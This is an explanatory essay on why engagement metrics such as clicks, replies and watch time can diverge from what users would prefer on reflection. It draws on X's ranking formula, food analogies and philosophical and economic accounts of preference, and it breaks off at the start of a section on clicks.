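# Engagement metrics as proxies for user preference: why clicks and watch time can diverge from what people would prefer on reflection

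## What feeds are tuned for, and the comparison with sugar, fat and salt

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce the main feeds on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. They differ from search engines mainly because the user does not have to type a query. Most of them rank items by predicting whether the user will click, watch, like, reply or share. Companies use counts and durations of these actions, called engagement metrics, as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for what the user would like to see. Critics consider this a poor proxy. They argue that clicks and minutes watched measure how strongly an item attracts people in the moment, much as sales of sugar, fat and salt reflect appetite, and can miss what the same people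 would prefer if they thought about it.

Early recommender systems relied on ratings from users. GroupLens, a mid-1990s filter for posts on the discussion network Usenet, had readers rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But few people would rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a September 2020 workshop held by Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups. Designers turned to behaviour, which users supply without extra effort. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's past clicks.

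### From billions of posts to one screen

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, divides the process of building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly and roughly cuts the remaining items, which can run to billions, to a set small enough to examine closely. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) puts that set at a few hundred. Ranking then scores every candidate for this user at this moment, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

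X publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can look at these stages in a working system. X's engineers announced the current release on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the description that accompanies the code, which X (2026) updated in May, candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by anyone else that a model finds similar to what the user has engaged with before. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts the user has already seen. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, from liking and replying to muting the author. The score is a weighted sum:

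score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Engagement-based ranking orders items by a weighted sum of user actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The weights strongly affect the ranking of posts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a mute −30. One user's candidate posts include a clear explanation of how to claim a tax refund and a declaration that people from the user's home town cannot drive.

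| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a mute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax refund | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 |
| Home town insult | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.02 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.47 |

The user is six times as likely to like the useful post, but the irritating one still scores more than twice as high because it draws replies. Lowering the weight on a reply reverses the order only if the weight drops below 5. A heavier penalty for mutes could also reverse it, but because mutes are rare, the penalty would have to exceed 80. The score counts a grateful reply and a furious one the same, which is why Moehring and colleagues class comments as an ambiguous signal.

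X's description gives the formula but not the weights. Some weights became public in 2023, when the company, then still called Twitter, released an earlier version of its code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), draws on a file that a former Facebook data scientist found in that release. Taken at face value, the file shows that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. A reply that the original author answered was worth 75 retweets. These figures are out of date, but the weights for replies are much larger than the invented weight of 10.

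Engineers usually decide whether to change a weight by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the old version or the new one, then ship the version that does better on the metric the company has picked. Engagement can therefore affect the feed twice, through the score and through the test used to evaluate the score. If the test counts replies, a higher weight on replies will tend to win. Moehring and colleagues report that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and that a test lasting a few weeks reveals little about how people feel after a year. They want platforms to run holdout experiments, which shield a group of users from design changes for twelve months or more, and to publish the results.

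Platforms that sell advertisements have a strong reason to maximise time and activity, but Partnership on AI notes that engagement also dominates at public-interest organisations such as the BBC. Narayanan gives a more mundane reason for its use, which is that engagement, defined as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, can be measured for every item shown. A company may care about revenue, contented users or retention (whether people come back over weeks or months), but nobody has a good way to trace how placing one post third on one person's screen affects any of these. Developers know that engagement is a stand-in, and they have replaced one version with another when it worked badly. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for the rate of clicks, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and it then moved to expected watch time.

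### The argument in five premises

The case against engagement as a target has five parts.

1. Engagement metrics record what people do in the moment.
2. The same people also have reflective preferences, meaning what they would endorse wanting after informed and unhurried thought.
3. The two differ in systematic ways.
4. A system that optimises the first can therefore fail the second.
5. Better targets are available.

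Later sections test these premises, which are not equally secure. Premise 1 is close to a definition, although it ignores some real differences between signals. Moehring and colleagues place signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative, with resharing an unread link near one end and bookmarking near the other. They also put long comments at the deliberative end, but concede in a footnote that a long comment may be an impulsive rant. Because some signals reflect deliberation, an objection to every use of behavioural data would be too broad.

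The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If clicks missed people's preferences at random, a recommender system could average out the errors because it has so much data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million videos. But if the error is systematic, as when an insult reliably draws more replies than the reader would approve of, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

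Premise 4 is that the failure can happen, which leaves open how often it happens and how much harm it does. Premise 5 turns the complaint into a proposal. A ranking system has to optimise something, and in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what social media should optimise for if not engagement, and say the question is not rhetorical. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth could reasonably keep engagement as the least bad option.

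In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon made a version of this argument in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. They wrote that clicks, time spent and daily active users are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They preferred to target the user's "extrapolated volition", what the person would want to do given more information and time to deliberate, which is close to reflective preference. They treated the gap as a problem of alignment, getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. They also argued that working on feeds was good practice for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, because recommender systems have billions of users and face constant attack from governments and marketers, so researchers quickly find out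 whether an idea works.

Vendrov and Nixon also tried to estimate the size of the problem. People spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better feeds improved the experience of that time by 1%, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years annually (one equals a year in full health). The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

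An economist will ask why companies have not already built aligned feeds if they are worth so much. Vendrov and Nixon offered three possible explanations. Such feeds may have little commercial value, they may be very hard to build, or the solution may be a public good in which every firm underinvests. They favored a mixture of the second and third. The first deserves more attention than they gave it because it threatens premise 5 in practice, since a target can be better for users and still lose every A/B test that measures minutes spent. They also recognized that companies could use the same tools for other ends, such as increasing anger rather than reducing it.

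The original essay also claimed that recommender systems had harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people politically. After a commenter objected, a note added on 18 October 2021 called the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems "quite weak and speculative" and said that the main argument did not strongly depend on that passage. The point about the main argument seems right, because none of the five premises mentions radicalisation or lost friendships, and a feed goes against what someone would prefer on reflection if it takes up an evening they would rather have spent differently. But without measured harm, the importance of the problem rests on guesses like the 1%.

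### Obesity, a restaurant and a bowl of chips

The worry that what holds an audience may not be good for it is older than the internet, and Partnership on AI mentions the sensational "yellow" press as an earlier case. danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, compared the problem to diet in a talk at the Web 2.0 Expo on 17 November 2009. In the published text, *Streams of Content, Limited Attention* (boyd, 2010), she argues, without citing a study for the biology, that human bodies seek out fat and sugar because both are rare in nature, and that people attend in the same way to whatever is violent, sexual or humiliating to others. She warns that if we are not careful, we will develop "the psychological equivalent of obesity".

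Neither salt nor ranking algorithms appear in boyd's version of the comparison. She was writing about streams of posts and links that people passed to one another, when social media companies had barely begun to use recommender systems. According to Narayanan, Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. In boyd's account, people choose for themselves from too much content, and those who want attention keep adding gossip.

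In the *New York Times* essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Zeynep Tufekci (2018), then an associate professor at the University of North Carolina, writes that cravings for fat, salt and sugar served people well when food was scarce. She likens YouTube to a restaurant that refills diners' plates as soon as they finish, with food that gets sweeter and fattier as their tastes adjust. When the health department complains, the managers reply that they are "merely serving us what we want". That reply is a short version of the strongest defence of engagement-based ranking, and it relies on revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want.

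Tufekci had limited evidence for her claim about extremism. She had watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, then opened a second account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and found that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme material in both cases. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called this an informal experiment when he reported it in *Fortune* the next day. Tufekci herself wrote that good data was hard to come by, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation as a first sign of confirmation. By 2020, the reading list from Partnership on AI's workshop included a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that complicated her claim by finding that people's consumption of far-right content on YouTube was consistent with broader patterns across the web. Her restaurant comparison doesn't depend on the claim about extremism, since a restaurant can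 overfeed people on ordinary food.

Moehring and colleagues retell a smaller version of the food comparison, taken from a formal model described in its own section below. A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, unaware that the guest was hoping to eat better. The host has nothing to sell and wants to please his guest, but he mistakes the empty bowl for a request, so the same mistake could happen on a platform with no advertisers.

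### How far the comparison holds

A restaurant's cook can find out how much sugar, fat and salt is in a dish, but a platform can't measure a video's value to the person watching it. It can record that someone watched for four minutes and process the words and images, but neither shows what those four minutes were worth to that person. Partnership on AI says that anyone can tell whether an article led to a click or a share, while its contribution to well-being is much harder to detect, and that clickbait depends entirely on this difference. Tufekci's managers know what they are serving, but platform engineers often do not, which weakens the charge that they knowingly cause harm. It also makes the remedy harder, because they have no measured ingredient to reduce, as a cook could reduce sugar.

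Platforms can measure some of what clicks and watch time miss. Some score posts for toxicity or for how likely they are to be spam. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they are with its recommendations. A model can then predict how people who were never asked would answer, and the platform can add those predictions to the ranking score. Survey answers are the closest thing a feed has to a nutrition label. They are scarce because people are less willing to answer when asked too many questions, and those who do answer may differ from those who don't.

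Even a good content label would have to vary from person to person. Salt can be measured in grams for everyone, though its effect depends on who eats it, but it is hard to say even what the ingredients of content are. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse a user's request for dieting videos if it can infer that the user may have an eating disorder. The same videos could be harmless to another viewer. Nutrition science has its own disputes, but the question of what recommender systems should promote is less settled. By Moehring and colleagues' count, Stray and colleagues list more than thirty values for these systems to serve, and some of them conflict, such as free expression and safety.

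Feeds also choose from far more items than a restaurant menu offers. Netflix had about 18,000 titles when it ran a public contest for better recommendations in 2006. Social media platforms choose among billions of posts, with new ones arriving all the time, and X's filters remove posts the user has already seen. Nobody could inspect all those posts before users see them. With billions of items to choose from, a ranking system is more likely to find one that a particular person cannot resist, but also one that the same person would be glad to have seen. Diners who want to eat better may have to give up something they enjoy, whereas users of a feed might often find an item that appeals to them immediately and that they would still choose on reflection, if the system had some way to look for it.

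Finally, the comparison treats appetite as natural. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, did the same in 2018 when he described a "natural pattern" in which people engage more with a post, on average, the closer it comes to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Moehring and colleagues reply that the pattern is not natural, because creators shape their posts to suit whatever the ranking rewards. Food manufacturers also adjust their recipes to sales, so the comparison may hold better on this point than on biology. Zuckerberg's admission is some evidence for premise 3 because he ran the company, but it summarised internal research that outsiders could not check. Facebook's researchers could see the gap between engagement and liking only because they had asked people afterwards, since engagement figures alone measure only how popular the posts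 were.

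## What it means to prefer something on reflection, and why it might count for more

Asking people afterwards, as Facebook did, doesn't settle what they prefer, because someone can be glad of something they hadn't wanted, or want something that doesn't make them better off. Economists and philosophers have separate terms for being glad of something, wanting it and benefiting from it, but people arguing about feeds often confuse the three.

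### Six meanings of "prefer"

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices. If a shopper takes *a* when she could have afforded *b*, she reveals a preference for *a* over *b*. The theory also requires consistency, so she must not take *b* on another day when she could also afford *a*. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions. This definition requires no access to the person's thoughts, which suits engineers who have only logs of behaviour.

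On a feed, it is hard to say what *b*, the rejected option, was. Someone watching a video on TikTok has turned down the next video, which she hasn't seen, along with sleep and everything else she could have done with the minute. If she watches prank videos at midnight and skips them at breakfast, either her choices violate the consistency condition or a prank video at midnight is a different good from the same video at breakfast.

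A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat it as a proxy for what people would choose after careful consideration. The proxy is imperfect because people can answer a question as thoughtlessly as they tap a video. Stated preferences can also cover things that no single click expresses. In Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old girl whose feed had filled up with posts about school proms and who reacted, "bro, can I see something else?" She was objecting to the mix, and might have been happy with any one of the posts.

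Critics of feeds often borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between first-order desires, which are desires to do something, and second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain first-order desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

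*Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, retells an example that shows why Frankfurt distinguished second-order volitions from second-order desires. A psychologist who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to end up taking the drug. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he craves the drug but wants a different desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

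An informed or idealised preference is what a person would want if she knew more and reasoned better. In a well-known version from 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The informed self's role as an adviser matters for media because someone who already knew everything would have no use for a documentary, but might still advise her less informed self to watch it.

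In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one mind could hold all the knowledge that such accounts require. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like, and some lives would feel different to anyone who had already tried the others. Rosati also asked why an ordinary person should defer to somebody whom the process had changed so much. A defender can reply that less knowledge is enough, so that a viewer judging a video needs to know only roughly what is in it and what else she could do with the time. This makes the idea usable, but someone has to decide how much information is enough.

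When people judge an event afterwards, they can draw on their experience of it, but the event itself may have produced their satisfaction. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines Gretchen, who enjoys the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. When the employer moves salads and fruit to the most visible places, she starts choosing those and enjoys them too. She would have been satisfied under either arrangement, so her satisfaction doesn't show which was better for her.

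Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that it consists in getting what one prefers, even when the preferences are informed and rational. People sometimes act on false beliefs or knowingly choose against their own interests. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports that he still treats preferences as usually good evidence of wellbeing, because most people consider what will be good for them when they choose.

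A reflective preference is what a person would endorse wanting after informed and unhurried thought. This definition takes the idea of endorsement from Frankfurt and the requirement that the person be informed from Railton. Nobody can observe reflective preferences directly, and they differ from wellbeing, because a fully informed person might endorse doing years of exhausting work for other people.

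### Endorsed, healthy and empowering

Someone who compares a feed with junk food may mean that people wouldn't endorse what they consume, that it is bad for their health, or that it doesn't expand what they can do. These complaints are easy to confuse when the subject is food, because people who resolve to eat better usually have in mind roughly what a doctor would recommend. But a grandmother can wholeheartedly endorse a second slice of birthday cake that does nothing for her health, and a man who takes his pills only because his family nags him gets healthier without endorsing them. A cooking lesson might make someone more capable, which neither the cake nor the pills will do.

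*Misconceptions about nudges* distinguishes educative nudges, such as calorie labels, which strengthen people's ability to choose, from noneducative ones, such as a cafeteria layout that favours healthy food. Either might lead a diner to choose the same salad, but she also learns something from the labels that she can use at the next restaurant.

Matthew Yglesias shifts between these standards in a 2022 essay in his newsletter Slow Boring. He appeals to endorsement when he describes overeating as a clash between first-order and second-order preferences and applies the idea to feeds. But his example of a good recommendation is closer to empowerment. A teacher told him to read S. E. Finer's three-volume history of government, and Yglesias interprets the advice as a belief that the book would help him become a better version of himself. The two standards differ because many people would endorse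 spending an evening without trying to improve themselves.

### Four cases

Four invented users show where the definitions agree and differ. Ana laughs at a forty-second video of a goat on a trampoline and is happy she spent the time on it. Ben saves a documentary about the Suez Canal and never watches it. Chandra reads a report on a famine to the end, and it upsets her, but she is glad she read it. Dan joins an argument about a football referee, writes eleven replies and later regrets it.

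| Does the person prefer it, or benefit? | Ana: silly video | Ben: saved documentary | Chandra: famine report | Dan: argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Yes | Saves it, then picks other things | Yes | Yes, eleven times |
| Stated preference, in advance | Perhaps not | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Second-order volition | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Informed preference | Yes | Depends on the film | Yes | Probably not |
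| Satisfaction afterwards | Yes | Nothing to judge | Glad but upset | No |
| Wellbeing | Slightly better | Unchanged | Uncertain | Worse |
| Healthy | No effect | No effect | Costs some sleep | Costs some sleep |
| Empowering | No | Only if he watches it | Possibly | Hardly |

Ana endorses watching the goat video even though it has no educational value. If someone asked her in general terms what she wanted from her feed, she might ask for more science and fewer goat videos, so her stated preference could be a worse guide than her behaviour to what she prefers on reflection. A platform that hid the video for her own good would be imposing a standard she hasn't accepted.

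Ben's behaviour supports both sides, because saving a film is as much an action as ignoring it. One explanation is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Beshears and colleagues give an example that fits him. An activity costs 4 units of effort and yields a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person counts everything after the present moment at half its value. When he considers the activity in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future:

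−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

When the moment comes, the cost is immediate and only the benefit shrinks:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

So Ben always intends to watch the film tomorrow. Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't guide anyone in a case like this, because they reveal two conflicting sets of preferences, and picking one requires a further assumption about what matters. But Ben may not be weak-willed. Like Frankfurt's psychologist, he might want to feel a desire without wanting to act on it, in his case a desire to watch serious films on a Tuesday night. He may also have guessed correctly that the film is dull.

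Chandra's case shows the difference between endorsement and mood. A feed designed to keep her cheerful would hide the famine, and she would object if she knew. Kim and colleagues use the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between what people would desire if they were rational and informed, what is in their interests, and what they value as morally right. Chandra's reading may serve her values while somewhat harming her interests. This is one of the situations Hausman had in mind when he distinguished preference from wellbeing.

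Dan resembles the unwilling addict, and he is the only one of the four whose action conflicts with nearly everything else in the table. But if he would have gone to bed pleased had he won the argument, he regrets losing it rather than joining it. And if he doesn't care which of his desires moves him, he is a wanton, so he has no second-order volition for the feed to frustrate.

An engagement score would be high for Ana, Chandra and Dan. Dan's would probably be highest, given how heavily replies can count.

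### Reasons to give reflection more weight

Frankfurt's own reason concerns freedom. He holds that a person has free will when she is free to will what she wants to will. In a passage from his 1971 paper quoted by Pomona College, he writes that someone whose will differs from her second-order volitions feels the lack of this freedom. Nobody forces Dan to keep typing, so he acts freely in the ordinary sense, but he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

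The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are just more desires, and asked why being about other desires should give them authority. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no higher-level question remains. This is a plausible description of how people make up their minds, but people can commit themselves decisively to something foolish. Nor did Frankfurt claim that a second-order volition must express a moral view. He gives a good reason to say that Dan's evening was not fully his own, but much less reason to think that what Dan endorses would be good for him.

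Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, starts from welfare. He and the economist Richard Thaler wrote *Nudge* (2008), which recommends steering people through warnings, reminders and defaults while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their test is whether such measures make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein treats people's own judgements as a good but imperfect guide to their welfare and distinguishes three kinds of case.

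In the easiest of Sunstein's cases, people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so he is glad when his doctor sends text messages. In others, people recognise that they have a problem of self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet finally make him quit. In the hardest cases, the intervention itself creates the preference. Mary's insurer enrols her automatically in a cheap health plan and she is content with it, but she would have been just as content if it had enrolled her in an expensive one. Sunstein admits that his test can't show which plan is better for her, though it still rules out any option that people would dislike afterwards. Much of what a recommender system does may be closer to Mary's case, because a user who gets used to cookery videos or to chess videos might be equally happy with either.

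How many people are in Ted's position is an empirical question. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control. Seventy per cent agreed, though only 15% agreed strongly. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply that reuses Sunstein's title, points out that it is very easy to agree when asked about any issue, large or small. The question also began "Many people believe", which nudges people to agree. Sugden would prefer to count how many people use tools for restraining themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, which is too few to support Sunstein's 70%. But this measure misses anyone who wants to stop and can't bring himself to press the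 button.

Beshears and colleagues define normative preferences as those that represent a person's actual interests. They name five warning signs that a choice is likely to misrepresent these preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and delayed consequences. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, for example, may have revealed only that she misunderstands the risk. But they take some choices at face value, such as a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, which they think reveals a preference that everyone should respect.

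Evidence on passive choice comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% to 96% had. It is hard to believe that so many people's real views about saving depended on the form. Autoplay similarly adds watch time from people who have made little active choice. Clicks and watch time can also diverge from what users would prefer on reflection because creators use thumbnails as marketing, because the tiredness from watching late comes only the next morning, and because no user can survey the billions of posts she might have seen.

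Limited experience is the warning sign that fits feeds least well. Many users have thousands of hours of practice, and Beshears and colleagues say that experienced people's choices deserve more weight. They report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee cuts someone's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. A defender of engagement metrics could argue that anyone who still opens TikTok every night after four years has had time to learn what it does for her. One answer is that Beshears and colleagues make this claim about stable environments, whereas a feed changes with every update. Another is that people learn less clearly from a wasted evening than from a $30 charge. Both answers are reasonable, but they are weaker for someone who has given up an app for months and then deliberately gone back.

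### Whether the calm self is more honest

In a calm moment, people may say they want what they think they ought to want. Yglesias quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who found Instagram's short videos more compelling than his friends' posts and felt guilty about watching them. He described a big difference between "I ought to" and "I want to". Yglesias thinks a truly interesting feed would leave people satisfied rather than guilty. But Thompson's guilt may come from a belief, common among people who write for a living, that short videos are a waste of time.

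Yglesias suspects that technology executives, many of them slim and disciplined, believe people really want to overeat and that their talk of healthy eating is "hollow virtue signaling". He replies that his wish to stop snacking is authentic and that he is deceiving himself when he says one chip won't hurt. He may be right about himself, but he doesn't explain how anyone else could tell whether he is.

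To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim and colleagues asked 20 Americans in their late teens and early twenties, whose stated and revealed preferences differed, to design a news feed for an invented person. Compared with a feed designed to maximise engagement, the participants' feeds drew on more reliable sources, as rated by the company NewsGuard, and the participants considered them more satisfying. Designing for someone else removes that pressure but may add another distortion, since people may choose what they think is good for the other person instead of what that person would prefer. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, because they took the gap's existence as established and wanted to know how people understand it.

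The best reply to the objection that self-reports are signalling comes from Beshears and colleagues, who point out that people signal through behaviour too. A user who shares a petition with 400 friends has an audience, while one who answers a private survey may not. They think economists should neither take self-reports at face value nor ignore them, and they find it strange to infer what someone wants without considering her own view. Their argument supports treating stated preferences as evidence, but it doesn't show that those preferences should override what people do.

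Being calm can also distort a choice. In a 1998 field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues, who describe the experiment, agree that the pattern looks irrational but add that it doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational choice. Being full affects people's choices just as being hungry does, and nobody has shown that it makes them better judges of what they will want a week later.

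### Whether there is a consistent chooser to consult

Infante and colleagues question whether people always have a reflective preference to find. They criticize preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell, with a complete set of preferences that never depend on context.

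An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty of deciding which preference should count. Students who could take either a mug or some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it wanted a median of $7.12. Receiving a mug a few minutes earlier is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't make either figure mistaken.

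Infante and colleagues then imagine someone without any of the flaws that Sunstein and Thaler blame for bad decisions. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh health against enjoyment. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct way to do that. If his reasoning leaves the question open, his choice can depend on the display, as Joe's does, without being an error. Joe may therefore have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for a planner to discover.

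This also weakens a common psychological argument against feeds. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe engagement-based ranking as triggering System 1, the fast, automatic part of thinking, to the detriment of the slower, more reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues accept that the division may be useful, but they see System 2 as a late addition in evolution that mainly supports decisions, and they find no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

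Sunstein replies that in many standard cases a nudge affects people who are biased or uninformed and leaves others unmoved, which suggests that it does correct mistakes. Beck (2023) defends purification differently in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, arguing that it needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). An analyst could then ask which choice fits with the rest of what Joe cares about, without imagining a version of him who has thought it through. This deals with the psychological objection, but it may not identify a single choice, because both the cake and the fruit may fit with what Joe cares about.

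The two sides are closer on particular cases than on theory. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it buys the same energy from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. Sugden also accepts Sunstein's test for people who acknowledge a problem of self-control, so he could agree that Dan would be better off without his argument. But he denies that a contented user always has a hidden ranking of goats, chess and cookery. If he is right, reflective preference can rule out some items but leave many others unranked, and a feed still has to put those in order. Infante and colleagues do not object to a model that makes inconsistent preferences consistent so that they can be used, as long as nobody claims that the result is what the person really wanted.

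### Discarding the choices people make in error

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion in 2007 and 2009 that relies on choices and sets some of them aside. Infante and colleagues describe it as similar to preference purification. Each choice situation has a set of objects and a set of ancillary conditions, which are features of the setting that may affect behaviour but that the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as where the cake stands on the counter. For two objects *x* and *y*, the basic rule is:

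*x* ranks above *y* if the person picks *x* over *y* under every ancillary condition.

If a person's choice changes with the conditions, the rule gives no ranking. To reduce this ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to disregard choices made under conditions that impair the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what she has decided.

Suppose a user can watch another video or stop. She keeps watching when the next video starts automatically, stops when a screen asks whether to go on, and stops when she sets a limit in the morning. These choices conflict, so the rule gives no answer. If an analyst excludes the autoplay choice because she wasn't paying attention, stopping ranks above watching. But another analyst might think autoplay is harmless and exclude the morning choice instead, because the user couldn't yet know how good the videos would be. The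 two remaining choices conflict, so the rule again gives no answer.

The criterion's strength is that it doesn't assume hidden preferences and leaves a question open when the choices don't settle it. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which conditions are irrelevant and which choices are suspect. Evidence can help with some of these decisions, as when a viewer can't remember anything about the last three videos. It helps less with Dan, who paid close attention to every reply he wrote. To discard his choices, an analyst would have to decide that anger kept him from doing what he had resolved to do, and would probably have to ask him what that was.

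### Acting on wishes that people haven't expressed

If a platform concludes that Dan would be glad to miss the argument and hides it from him, it acts on a wish he never expressed and against what he was trying to do. Infante and colleagues point out that calling someone's choice a mistake makes this kind of paternalism easier to accept. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrides a real desire for something the child enjoys, and doesn't have to pretend that the child has made an error.

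Sunstein accepts the word "paternalism" but distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satellite navigation device is designed on the assumption that it can find a better route than the driver can, but it leaves the destination to her. Sugden objects that the word loses its meaning if every voluntarily hired expert is paternalistic, including gardeners and car mechanics. The comparison also fits feeds poorly, because most users never enter anything like a destination. A platform that infers Dan's reflective preferences is therefore guessing at his ends as well as the means to them.

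Sunstein and Thaler also argue that steering is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and a recommender system has to put some post at the top. So avoiding paternalism can't be a reason to default to engagement-based ranking, which also influences what people choose. Infante and colleagues reply that people who know their choices depend on context might still want those who serve them to respect those choices. On this view, a platform that follows Dan's clicks at least doesn't claim to know his interests better than he does. Yglesias, by contrast, thinks engineers are responsible for what their systems serve, just as an editor can't excuse a stupid headline by saying that people clicked on it.

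How a platform acts on its guess may matter as much as whether the guess is right. In the Harvard Gazette, Sunstein says he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one recommends a new book on behavioural economics. He objects to manipulation, which he defines as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A feed that exploits Dan's temper would be manipulative by this definition, and a feed that secretly hid arguments from him might be too, since he would have nothing to deliberate about. If the platform asked him first and let him change his mind, it could act on the same guess without bypassing his judgement.

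Beshears and colleagues propose a similar limit for governments and employers, which they compare to doctors advising patients. They would allow such advice only when several measures of a person's interests agree and she is free to ignore it. When the measures conflict, they want the adviser to withdraw. Dan would probably meet the first condition, because what he says in advance agrees with what he feels afterwards, but Ben would not. A platform can't withdraw from Ben's case, though, because it has to put the documentary somewhere in the order, and if it ranks by clicks, he will probably never see it again.

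## How clicks and watch time come apart from preference

A feed that ranks Ben's documentary far down may be predicting his behaviour perfectly. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers train a recommender system to predict clicks and hope to learn what people prefer, although people can click mindlessly. Clicks and preferences can also diverge for other reasons. The causes are worth separating because a change that removes one can leave the others in place or make them worse.

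### A click comes before the content

Someone deciding whether to open an article has seen only a headline, a picture and perhaps the publisher's name. A click therefore shows what they expected of the article, or just that they were curious.

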